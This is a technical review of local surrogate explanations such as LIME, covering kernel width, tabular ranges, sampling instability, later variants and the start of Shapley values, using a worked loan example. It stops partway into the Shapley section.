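# Local surrogate explanations of opaque machine learning models: what they can show, where they fail, and what should justify trust

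## Why accurate models became opaque and explanations were added afterwards

A local surrogate explanation is a simple account of how a complicated machine learning model behaves near one input. It is usually a short list of features with weights. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, for example, the list might show that sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can then compare the list with what she knows about flu. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used this example to introduce LIME, one of the main methods for producing such lists.

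The list comes from a second, much simpler model, fitted afterwards to approximate the first model's predictions for patients similar to this one. This roundabout arrangement arose because people who built predictive models mostly chose them for accuracy, and the most accurate ones were often too complex for anyone to understand.

### What a model is and how people score it

A predictive model is a function *f* that takes features *x*, the recorded facts about a case, and returns an output *f*(*x*), which may be a class, a probability or a quantity. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes an early example from Breiman's years as a consultant. In the mid-1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. The features were more than 450 weather variables, the output was the next day's ozone level, and the records covered seven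 years.

Training means adjusting the numbers inside *f* until its outputs on past cases are as close as possible to the known answers. A flexible function can reproduce its training cases almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, so modellers set some cases aside and measure held-out accuracy, the share of those cases that the finished model gets right. In the ozone project, the modellers trained on the first five years and tested on the last two. The final model raised too many false alarms, and the project failed.

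Breiman's paper, subtitled "The Two Cultures", uses the ozone story as part of an argument about two groups of statisticians. The first group, about 98% of statisticians by his estimate, assumed a form for the natural process that produced the data, fitted it, and drew conclusions from the fitted weights. The second treated that process as unknown and judged any model by how well it predicted held-out cases. Breiman sided with the second group. He pointed out that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, not nature's, so a model that predicts badly misrepresents nature even if it is easy to read.

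Scoring a model by held-out accuracy requires only its outputs and the right answers, so it works just as well on a model that nobody can understand.

### How selection for accuracy led to unreadable models

The simplest models can be read directly. A linear score multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Breiman once grew a tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and explained it to a group of judges. One of the questions was whether the case came from a certain district, and afterwards Breiman heard a judge say he had always known that district was slow. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

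A random forest improves the prediction by growing many trees, say 100, with some randomness in how each one picks its questions. Every tree classifies the new case, and the majority wins. Breiman compared single trees with forests on ten data sets. Five of them show the range of his results:

| Data set | Test error, single tree | Test error, forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
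| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| DNA | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |

The forest removed nearly three quarters of the errors on the letters dataset but almost none on the diabetes dataset, so the gain from complexity depends a good deal on the data. Whatever the data, nobody can follow a vote among 100 different trees, and Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability.

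Neural networks followed the same course. A network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and a deep network has many such layers. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* compared networks with ordinary decision trees on four tasks and found the networks more accurate on all four. On heart disease, the networks were 84.5% accurate, compared with 71.0% for a standard tree algorithm. These networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, tiny by present standards, but were already hard to interpret.

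Modellers who try several candidates and keep the one with the lowest test error will often end up with a random forest or a neural network, even if they never wanted an opaque model. Breiman thought they should get the accuracy first, then try to understand where it comes from. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is among those who deny that accuracy usually requires sacrificing interpretability, but the methods described here were developed on Breiman's assumption.

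### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin distinguishes two kinds of "black box", a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that is proprietary. Her standard example of the second is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The company keeps the formula secret. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, add that the tool's documentation suggests the formula is not especially complex, so an outsider who obtained it might well understand it. Burrell's article *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* lists a further source of opacity, the technical illiteracy of the people affected.

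Disclosure ends secrecy, and teaching helps with technical illiteracy, but neither does much for a deep network, because no one can follow how its millions of weights turn an input into an output, even if the weights are free to download. From here on, an opaque model is one whose path from input to output no person can follow, either because the model is too complex or because somebody withholds access.

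A model's readability depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a linear score with thousands of terms, or a very deep tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. An interpretable model is therefore one small and simple enough to read directly, such as a short rule list or a linear score with few terms.

### Explanations added after training

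When a model is unreadable, people can still study its behaviour from outside. Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which extracts information from a trained model without necessarily revealing its mechanism. People explain their own decisions in the second way, by giving reasons without describing what happened in their brains.

A common form of post hoc explanation is the surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the opaque one. Its fidelity is how closely it imitates that model. A global surrogate is meant to imitate the opaque model on all inputs, while a local surrogate is meant to do so only near a particular input.

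Global surrogates came before local ones. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed methods for extracting readable rules from trained networks in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, and warned that networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, also saw the poor comprehensibility of networks as the obstacle and extracted if-then rules to overcome it.

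Craven and Shavlik's method, TREPAN, has the most in common with later methods because it needs no knowledge of the network's internals. It generates artificial cases, has the network classify them, and grows a decision tree from the results. Because the network can label any number of cases, the algorithm always has enough data to choose the tree's next question. The trees had at most 15 questions. On heart disease, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases and was itself 81.8% accurate, compared with 71.0% for a tree grown directly on the data. On a task of recognising promoters, a kind of DNA sequence, agreement fell to 85.7%, so someone using the tree to work out the network's answer would have been wrong about one time in seven.

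A single small tree has to approximate the model on all inputs, but features that matter for one case may be irrelevant to another. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) therefore explained predictions one at a time. They took the gradient of the predicted probability at the input, which gives the rate at which the probability would change if each feature rose slightly. If a classifier gave no probability, they first fitted a smooth approximation to its predictions and took the gradient of that.

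Baehrens and colleagues showed the benefit of local explanations with a classifier that separated one iris species, *versicolor*, from two others. A summary over the whole data set would show that petal size matters. The local explanations showed that *setosa* flowers differed from *versicolor* by having smaller petals, and *virginica* flowers by having larger ones. Baehrens and colleagues also stated a limit that applies to every later method. The gradients explain the model, which "may or may not capture the true situation", so a faithful explanation of a model that is wrong about the world reproduces its mistake.

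LIME followed in 2016. It samples altered versions of one input, records the opaque model's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. It is model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any model, because it uses only the model's outputs. A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. They wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A complex model is too hard to understand for this, so it needs a separate "explanation model", which they defined as any interpretable approximation of the original.

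Lundberg and Lee also noticed that six existing methods, LIME among them, used an explanation model of the same form:

*g*(*z′*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z′*₁ + … + φ_M *z′*_M

Each *z′*ᵢ is 1 if piece *i* of the input is present and 0 if it is absent. The number φ₀ is the output with every piece absent, and each φᵢ is an attribution, the share of the prediction credited to piece *i*. For the flu patient, using invented numbers, the prediction starts at 0.10, sneezing adds 0.35, headache adds 0.25, and the absence of fatigue subtracts 0.10, giving a predicted probability of 0.60.

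### What held-out accuracy can hide

People may want such a list even after a model has passed its test. According to Lipton, they ask for interpretability when test performance doesn't measure what they care about in use. Ribeiro and colleagues described two main ways this happens.

Data leakage occurs when the training and test data contain a signal that will not be there in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, as might happen if a specialist clinic numbered its own patients. A model can use the number to score well on held-out patients from the same files, then fail at another hospital. Kapoor and Narayanan's running list of such errors in research, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields as of May 2024.

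Leakage can greatly inflate reported accuracy. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) graded published results by their degree of leakage. Mean accuracy was 80.16% in the five results with low leakage and 95.48% in the fourteen with high leakage. The groups are small and may differ in other respects, so leakage may not explain the whole 15-point gap. Leakage can also create the apparent advantage that led people to complex models. In four studies of civil war prediction on the Princeton University list, complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a decades-old linear scoring method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

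The other way is dataset shift, where the cases a model meets in use differ from those it was trained on. Even a modest change can greatly reduce accuracy. In 2019 Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) takes the loss as evidence that years of reusing the old test set had inflated the scores, but slightly harder photographs in the new set could produce a similar loss. Under either explanation, the old scores were a poor guide to accuracy on the new set.

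Both problems can leave a model dependent on a spurious feature, an input that predicts the answer in the training data but not in use. In a well-known case that Lipton retells, a model trained to predict death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the records, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would get less of the treatment that had kept them alive, and the pattern would no longer hold. Testing the model on held-out records from the same hospitals would not have revealed this, because those records contain the same pattern.

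A list of weighted features might reveal that a model is relying on the wrong evidence. A doctor who sees "asthma" counting towards low risk, or "patient ID" counting towards anything, knows that something is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues based much of their case for explanations on this. Their main example was a text classifier that was 94% accurate on held-out documents but relied on irrelevant features.

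However, this argument works only when the fault lies in a feature that a reader can recognise as illegitimate. Only seven of the 41 reviews on the Princeton University list mention illegitimate features among the errors. Most of the others concern faults such as a missing test set, duplicate records in the training and test data, or preparing both sets together. Those faults inflate the score without putting a suspicious feature into the model, so an explanation of a single prediction would look normal.

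### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished two decisions that both involve "trust". A doctor with one patient has to decide whether to act on a single prediction, while a hospital considering a purchase has to decide whether the model will behave reasonably across all the patients it will be used for. The answers can differ because even a good model makes some bad predictions, and a bad model makes many correct ones, some of them for sensible reasons.

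For the doctor, Ribeiro and colleagues offered an explanation of the prediction in front of her. They assumed that she could use her prior knowledge of the subject to accept or reject the reasons given, so the explanation is most useful to someone who could have judged the case fairly well without it. For the hospital, they offered explanations of several predictions, chosen to be representative. Judging the whole model from these is harder to justify, because a local surrogate is faithful near one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues themselves noted that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) likewise describes each local approximation as accurate only for a "slice" of the model, so even a dozen reassuring explanations leave the rest of it unexamined.

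Lipton doubted that trust needed explanations. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, he wrote, then a sufficiently accurate model should be trustworthy, and interpretability would serve no purpose. He allowed that trust could also mean, for instance, confidence that the model will still do well when the real objectives differ from the training objective, or that it makes mistakes only where people would too. But some of that could also be tested, with better data and more realistic trials. Doboszewski and Elder, writing about astronomy, argue that scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable without understanding how it works, provided that they can check its results independently with other methods.

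This leaves two questions. What does a reader learn from a local explanation about the prediction and the model behind it? And should people accept an opaque model because its outputs come with explanations, accept it because it has a record of being right under the conditions in which they will use it, or insist on a model they can read?

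## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

What a reader can learn from a local explanation depends on how its numbers are computed. LIME computes them by testing the model on altered versions of one input, a procedure simple enough to carry out by hand on a very small model. Doing so shows that one prediction can have several quite different explanations, depending on how much weight LIME gives to inputs far from the original.

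### From one input to a short list of weights

An opaque model's features often mean nothing to people. A text classifier may turn each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and an image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore built explanations from interpretable components, units that a person can recognise and a program can switch on or off. In a text, the components are words. In a photograph, they are superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels with similar colours. In a table of numbers, they are usually ranges, such as an income between 30,000 and 45,000.

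Call the input *x*. LIME describes each altered version of it with a mask *z′*, a string with a 1 for every component still present and a 0 for every one removed. The altered text, image or row itself, which the opaque model can read, is *z*. An explanation then takes six steps:

1. Draw a random mask. In the original version, the program first picks how many components to keep and then picks which ones.
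2. Build *z* from the mask. Words with a 0 disappear from the text, and image patches with a 0 turn grey or take on their average colour.
3. Run the opaque model on *z* and record the output *f*(*z*), for instance the probability of the predicted class.
4. Give this result a weight, *π*ₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance between *x* and *z*, and *σ* is the kernel width.
5. Repeat these steps *N* times, then select the *K* components that best account for the outputs.
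6. Fit a linear model to those *K* components by weighted least squares.

The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In step 4, an exact copy of *x* has weight 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at a distance of *σ* and to 0.02 at 2*σ*. For step 5, Ribeiro and colleagues used the lasso, a form of linear regression whose penalty forces most coefficients to zero. The program relaxes the penalty, and components enter the model one after another, until the model has *K* of them.

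Most of the computing time goes into step 3. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered inputs. Explaining a prediction by Inception, a large image network of the time, took about ten minutes.

The six steps are an approximate way to solve one minimisation problem:

*ξ*(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*)

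*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) = Σ *π*ₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

Here *ξ*(*x*) is the explanation of *x*, *f* is the opaque model, and *G* is the family of simple models allowed as surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues chose linear models, but the formula also allows small trees or rule lists. *L* measures infidelity as the weighted sum, over all altered inputs, of the squared gap between the opaque model's output and the surrogate's. The opaque model *f* takes the altered input itself, while the surrogate *g* takes only the mask.

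*Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. It could be the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero coefficients, but in practice it is zero for a linear model with at most *K* nonzero coefficients and infinite for one with more, so *K* is a hard limit on the length of the list. An exact solution would require searching every possible set of *K* components, so the program uses the lasso instead.

### A loan application with two components

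Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of repaying a loan, and the explanation has two components, a steady income and a clean payment record. The model's outputs for the four possible masks, all invented, are:

| Steady income | Clean payment record | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.9 |
| present | absent | 0.3 |
| absent | present | 0.2 |
| absent | absent | 0.1 |

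There are only four masks, so the program can use each one once instead of sampling at random. We first weight them equally, which corresponds to an extremely wide kernel. A steady income raises the output by 0.7 when the payment record is clean (from 0.2 to 0.9) and by 0.2 when it isn't (from 0.1 to 0.3). Least squares gives income a coefficient equal to the average of these increases, 0.45. For the payment record, the increases are 0.6 and 0.1, so the coefficient is 0.35.

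As the kernel narrows, every altered application loses weight, but the one missing both components loses weight fastest because it is farthest from the original. In the limit, only the other three masks affect the fit, and a linear model with a starting value and two coefficients can match all three exactly. The income coefficient becomes 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, the payment coefficient becomes 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the starting value is −0.4.

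If *D*² is simply the number of missing components, the results for several widths are:

| Kernel width *σ* | Weight with one component missing | Income | Payment record | Surrogate's output with both missing | Weighted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.025 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.47 | −0.17 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.59 | −0.38 | 0.99 |
| towards 0 | towards 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.40 | towards 1 |

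The first and last rows are both correct, but they describe different facts about the same prediction. The 0.45 is the average effect of a steady income over people with and without a clean record. The 0.7 is what this applicant would lose if her income became unsteady and nothing else changed. If she is about to give up her job, she needs the 0.7, and the 0.45 would badly mislead her.

The two pairs of coefficients also have different sums. The coefficients 0.45 and 0.35 add up to 0.8, the model's whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9, while 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3. Much of the model's confidence depends on having both components together, so removing either one loses that shared part, and the narrow kernel counts it in full in both coefficients. Subtracting both coefficients from 0.9 gives −0.4, an impossible probability, whereas the model's actual output is 0.1.

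The last column gives *R*², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for, with each output counted according to its weight. As the kernel narrows, the surrogate's answer for the fourth application gets steadily worse, but *R*² still rises towards 1 because that application has so little weight. A high *R*² therefore indicates a good fit only within the neighbourhood that the kernel defines.

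### What the kernel width decides

The two extremes of the loan example exist for any number of components. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) identified both. With a very wide kernel and all combinations of components in the fit, LIME's coefficients equal the Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power. A component's Banzhaf value is the unweighted average of how much the output changes when the component joins each combination of the others. With a very narrow kernel, the coefficients approach leave-one-out scores, the drop in output when one component alone is removed. The wide-kernel result follows from a known theorem, but Lin and colleagues supported the narrow-kernel result with an informal argument and numerical evidence and did not prove it.

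LIME's default kernel widths are close to the wide extreme. Lin and colleagues compared LIME at its default widths for images, text and tables with the Banzhaf value, using between 10 and 25 features, and found almost no difference. An ordinary LIME explanation is therefore "local" only in a weak sense: it describes combinations of this input's own components, but it gives nearly as much weight to versions with half the components missing as to versions with one missing.

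Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, give an example where this has a large effect. They applied LIME to a detector for handwritten digits that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a given shape are lit and 0 otherwise. When the shape fell across *p* patches, LIME gave each patch a coefficient of about 1/2^(*p*−1). A shape inside a single patch gave that patch a coefficient of 1, but with five patches each got only about 0.06. Removing any one of the five turned the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out would have given each a score of 1. LIME's coefficients were much smaller because a patch makes a difference only when the other four are all present, which is rare among random masks.

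Even so, one reason to prefer the wide kernel is that averages are steadier. Lin and colleagues calculated how far attributions can move when the model's outputs change a little, for instance after retraining. Ten components give 1,024 combinations, each with its own output. If these outputs shift by a total of 1 unit, measured as the square root of the summed squares, the Banzhaf attributions can shift by at most 0.06 units and leave-one-out attributions by as much as 3.3. Each leave-one-out score depends on just two outputs, and all ten scores share one of them, the output for the original input. The wide kernel's advantage depends on how the change in outputs is measured. If the limit is instead on the largest change in any single output, the worst-case bound is the same for both methods.

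In practice, users of the standard software cannot reach the narrow extreme. By default, the software's final step is a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) showed in *OptiLIME* that a narrow kernel makes the weights so small that this penalty dominates and pulls the coefficients towards zero. They also argued that the penalty serves no purpose here. Ridge regression helps with noisy data, but LIME's data have no noise because every recorded output is exactly what the opaque model returns for that input.

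### Coefficients for ranges of values

Tables of numbers need an extra step, because there is no obvious way to remove a person's age or income. By default, LIME splits each feature into four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training data. To make an altered row, it picks one range at random for each feature, then draws a value from it. The mask has a 1 for each feature whose altered value falls in the same range as the original.

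This limits how local the result can be. Each feature of an altered row has a one in four chance of landing in the original range, so a row with 13 features typically matches the original on about three of them. The chance of matching on all 13 is about one in 67 million, and LIME generates only 5,000 altered rows by default. The weights do little to correct this. The default kernel width grows with the number of features, so a typical altered row keeps more than half the weight of an exact match.

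What do the coefficients then mean? Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out the values on which they settle when the number of altered rows is large. Their test was to apply LIME to models so simple that the right answer is known in advance. For a linear model with a slope *λ*ⱼ for each feature *j*, they proved that

coefficient of feature *j* = *λ*ⱼ × (mean of the feature in the input's own range − average of its means in the other ranges)

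The coefficient is proportional to the model's partial derivative with respect to that feature. A feature with no influence on the model therefore gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this zero-coefficient property for nonlinear models too.

Changing the number of ranges that LIME divides a feature into can make the feature's coefficient vanish. For example, if a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, four ranges have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input with the value 1 falls in the third range, whose mean is 2.5, and the other three means average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five ranges, the input falls in the middle one, whose mean is 0. The other four means also average 0, so the coefficient is zero however steep the slope is. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten features.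 When they changed the number of ranges from four to five, all ten coefficients dropped to nearly zero.

The sign can mislead as well. If the input moves from 1 to −1 and the four ranges stay the same, it falls in the second range, and the same formula gives a coefficient of −3.33 times the slope. The coefficient is negative even though the model treats the feature identically on both sides of zero and a higher value always raises the output. This happens because the coefficient compares being in this range with being in some other range. A reader who takes it for a slope will get the direction wrong half the time in this example. Two inputs that fall in the same range for every feature always have the same explanation, up to sampling noise, however much the model's output differs between them.

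For a linear model, the kernel width does not appear in this formula. It does matter in a simplified version of LIME that Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed earlier in *Explaining the Explainer*. That version weights an altered row by its actual distance from the input, whereas the default version only counts how many ranges differ. Their example model had ten features but used only two of them, 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave these two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 and correctly gave the other eight zero. The model's two slopes are equally steep, so the sizes of the coefficients were a poor guide to them. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

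The cause is the same as with the five ranges. A coefficient reflects the difference between the weighted average of a feature inside the input's range and outside it. Changing the width shifts the weights, and at one width the two averages can be equal. A reader couldn't tell this from the explanation, since the first feature still had an ordinary coefficient.

With nonlinear models, the default version is also sensitive to kernel width, and changing the width can even change a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg found an example in a model trained on wine data. The loan example can show the same effect with different numbers. Suppose losing a steady income lowers the output by 0.1 for applicants with a clean record but raises it by 0.4 for those without one. A narrow kernel gives income a coefficient of 0.1, and equal weights give it −0.15.

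The simplified analysis also shows that adding more altered rows does not, in general, make the surrogate accurate. Even for a linear model, the gap between the surrogate's output and the model's output at the input being explained tends to a nonzero value as their number grows. The surrogate uses only the range each feature falls in, so it gives the same output for a whole block of inputs to which the model gives different outputs.

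Based on these results, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large kernel width, because coefficients are then least likely to vanish or behave erratically, and they consider the default width satisfactory. But a large width also makes the explanation less local. A user who wants to know how one small change would affect this applicant has reason to choose a narrow kernel, where the coefficients are least dependable.

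### Components that miss the cause and inputs that could not exist

A LIME explanation is limited by the components it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The colour tone belongs to the whole picture, so switching patches on and off cannot isolate it. LIME will still return a list of patches that looks like any other.

By default, the program fills a missing patch with that patch's average colour. If the patch was nearly uniform, such as a stretch of clear sky, the replacement is almost identical to the original and the model's output hardly changes. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that such a patch may get a coefficient near zero even if the model depends on it. Filling every missing patch with black avoids this but makes the altered pictures much stranger.

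*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 50 variants of LIME, several of which use better components for particular kinds of data. One uses a large segmentation model to cut photographs into recognisable objects. Another splits a music recording into vocals, drums and piano, so that the listener can hear which part led to the prediction. These components make explanations easier to understand, but somebody still has to choose them before seeing the explanation. To catch the sepia model, a user would need to include colour tone as a component, and she would probably do so only if she already suspected that the model relied on it.

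When LIME alters a table, it draws each feature independently, so the altered inputs lose any correlation between features in the real data. An altered loan application may describe a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. The opaque model's training data included no such applicant, and nobody has checked the model's outputs for one, but LIME still fits the surrogate to those outputs along with the rest. A faithful surrogate may therefore describe how the model behaves in cases that will never arise.

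Lin and colleagues compared ways to fill in missing features, including drawing values independently of the remaining features and drawing values that are plausible given those features. If the values are plausible, two models that agree on every realistic input are certain to get the same attributions. Independent values can give those models different attributions because the models may still differ on impossible inputs.

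Choosing plausible values requires estimating how each set of features depends on the others, which is difficult and prone to error. Lin and colleagues also found that using plausible values loosens the limit on how much attributions can change after a small change in the input, because the replacements may change with the input too. Among the variants in Knab and colleagues' survey that use plausible values, some replace missing words with words of similar meaning. Others train a second model to generate the altered inputs, so the explanation also depends on that model, which may be wrong.

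### Why repeated runs can disagree

Twenty components allow over a million masks, and a sample of 5,000 covers less than half a percent of them. Another run draws a different random sample and may give a different explanation.

The loan example shows how bad this can get in a tiny sample. Suppose a run uses only three of the four masks. If it omits the application with a clean record and no steady income, the income coefficient is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and the payment coefficient is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the payment record looks three times as important. If it omits the one with a steady income and no clean record, the income coefficient is 0.7 and the payment coefficient is 0.1. The order reverses, though the applicant, the model and the method are the same. The results disagree because the sample is small and the model is not additive. If the model had added up the two components, any three masks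 would have given the same coefficients.

Garreau and his co-authors proved, for both tables and images, that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of altered inputs grows, but the proofs are less useful for deciding how many to use. For images, the number that guarantees a stable result grows with the seventh power of the number of patches, so 100 patches would give a factor of 10¹⁴. The software's default is 1,000 altered images. Such bounds are very cautious, and the default was enough to match the theory closely in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments with the shape detector, although that detector is far simpler than the networks for which people use LIME.

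A user can check how much LIME's explanations vary by using two indices, described by Visani and colleagues, that compare repeated runs on the same input. One measures whether the runs select the same features, and the other whether they give a feature statistically equal coefficients. Both range from 0 to 1. The repeated runs require the opaque model to process several times as many altered inputs, which takes little computation for a small model but a lot for a large one. Fixing the random seed, so that the program draws the same masks each time, requires no extra computation but only hides the variation.

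It is also easy to make LIME more stable at the expense of accuracy. Visani and colleagues ran LIME at many kernel widths on a wavy curve with one feature. As the kernel widened, the coefficients varied less across runs and *R*² fell. This is expected because a straight line fitted to a longer stretch of a curve uses more data but follows the curve less closely.

Their method, OptiLIME, lets the user set a required *R*² and searches for the widest kernel that still achieves it. In the curve example, the search tried 60 widths, so one explanation took 60 fits. They also applied it, with a required *R*² of 0.9, to a model that predicts death risk from 79 features, using medical records of 14,407 people. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. A single global coefficient for age would have hidden this difference. With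 OptiLIME, the user no longer has to pick an arbitrary width but must choose an *R*², which, as the loan example shows, does not measure the fit outside the kernel.

Other methods change the sampling itself:

- DLIME uses no random samples. It groups the training data into clusters and fits the surrogate to real cases near the input. Repeated runs then agree exactly, and the cases are realistic. But as Visani and colleagues note, the approximation may be bad in regions with few training cases, and an unusual applicant is likely to be in such a region.
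- S-LIME estimates how many altered inputs a stable explanation needs and draws that many. For a complicated model, the number may be large.
- BayLIME combines the sampled outputs with prior beliefs about the coefficients. This steadies the result, but part of the explanation then comes from the prior and not from the model.

### When a straight line does not fit

Even with good components, realistic inputs and unlimited samples, the model may curve sharply or combine features in ways that no linear surrogate can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the altered inputs and showing the estimate to the user. They left for later work the idea of using such estimates to choose between kinds of surrogate.

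An obvious fix is a more flexible surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes HF-LIME, which changes LIME in two ways. It draws altered inputs directly from a ball around the original, instead of sampling everywhere and discounting distant inputs. It also replaces the straight line with a spline, a chain of straight pieces that can bend at chosen points and can include interactions between features.

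Shrestha and colleagues tested the method on five data sets with three types of opaque model. They measured the typical gap between the surrogate's probability and the model's over 50,000 new points near each input. LEMON, an earlier method, uses the same ball but keeps the linear surrogate. For a neural network trained on wine data with 13 features, the errors were:

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
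|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |

Over all the tests, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. A surrogate that always returned 0.5 could never have an error above 0.5, yet LIME's error on the neural network at its default width was no lower than 0.5. On another model trained on the same data, LIME's error was 0.652.

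The comparison somewhat favours LEMON and HF-LIME, though, because the test points came from the same kind of ball that they use for fitting, whereas LIME fits its surrogate to differently distributed points. Part of the 64.8% therefore reflects the choice of test. The 32% advantage over LEMON is better evidence for splines, since HF-LIME and LEMON share their sampling. That advantage varies from case to case. At the narrowest width, it vanishes for the neural network trained on wine data, but for the same type of network trained on diabetes data, HF-LIME's error was 0.001 and LEMON's was 0.015. The ball also ignores correlations between features, as LIME does, so HF-LIME may be more faithful to the model's behaviour on impossible inputs too.

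The spline takes longer to fit than a line. Shrestha and colleagues regard it as about equally interpretable, but it is harder to read because it replaces the single coefficient for each feature with several, each valid above or below some threshold, and some of them belong to pairs of features. A surrogate with enough bends could match the opaque model almost perfectly and be just as hard to read.

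It is hard to tell which of LIME's many variants is best. Knab and colleagues found that about half have no public code. Many papers therefore compare a new variant only with the original LIME, which is a weak baseline for the faults the variant was designed to fix. Knab and colleagues also found no agreed standard for evaluation, so gains reported for different variants, each on its own data and measure, cannot be compared.

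Anchors, a method by the inventors of LIME, produces a rule instead of coefficients. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. For a film review, the presence of "not" and "bad" together might be an anchor for a positive rating. A rule's precision is the share of altered inputs meeting its conditions for which the model's answer stays the same. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions.

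Suppose the bank approves a loan when the model's output is above 0.5, and that the four masks count equally. The rule "steady income" covers half of them but has a precision of only 50%, because the bank refuses the applicant without a clean record. The rule "steady income and clean payment record" covers a quarter of them and has a precision of 100%. This second rule shows that approval needs both components, which no pair of coefficients could show. Its conditions also define where it applies, whereas the reader of a linear explanation has to guess.

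Precise rules tend to be narrow, though. If a model combines many features, its anchors may have long lists of conditions and cover hardly anyone but the applicant. Precision is also estimated from altered inputs, so it has the same problems with sampling and unrealistic cases. A rule gives the conditions under which the bank's answer stays the same, but not how much the applicant's income and her payment record each contributed to the 0.9.

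## How Shapley values divide a prediction among features

In the loan example, a steady income and a clean payment record together raise the predicted probability of repayment from 0.1 to 0.9. It is not obvious how much of the 0.8 increase comes from each feature, because each adds more when the other is present. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same kind of problem in game theory in 1953, when he worked out how to share a payoff that several players have earned together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

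### Credit averaged over orders of arrival

Suppose the players arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the payoff on arrival. The credit depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over all possible orders. The loan example has only two:

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Payment record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Payment record first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
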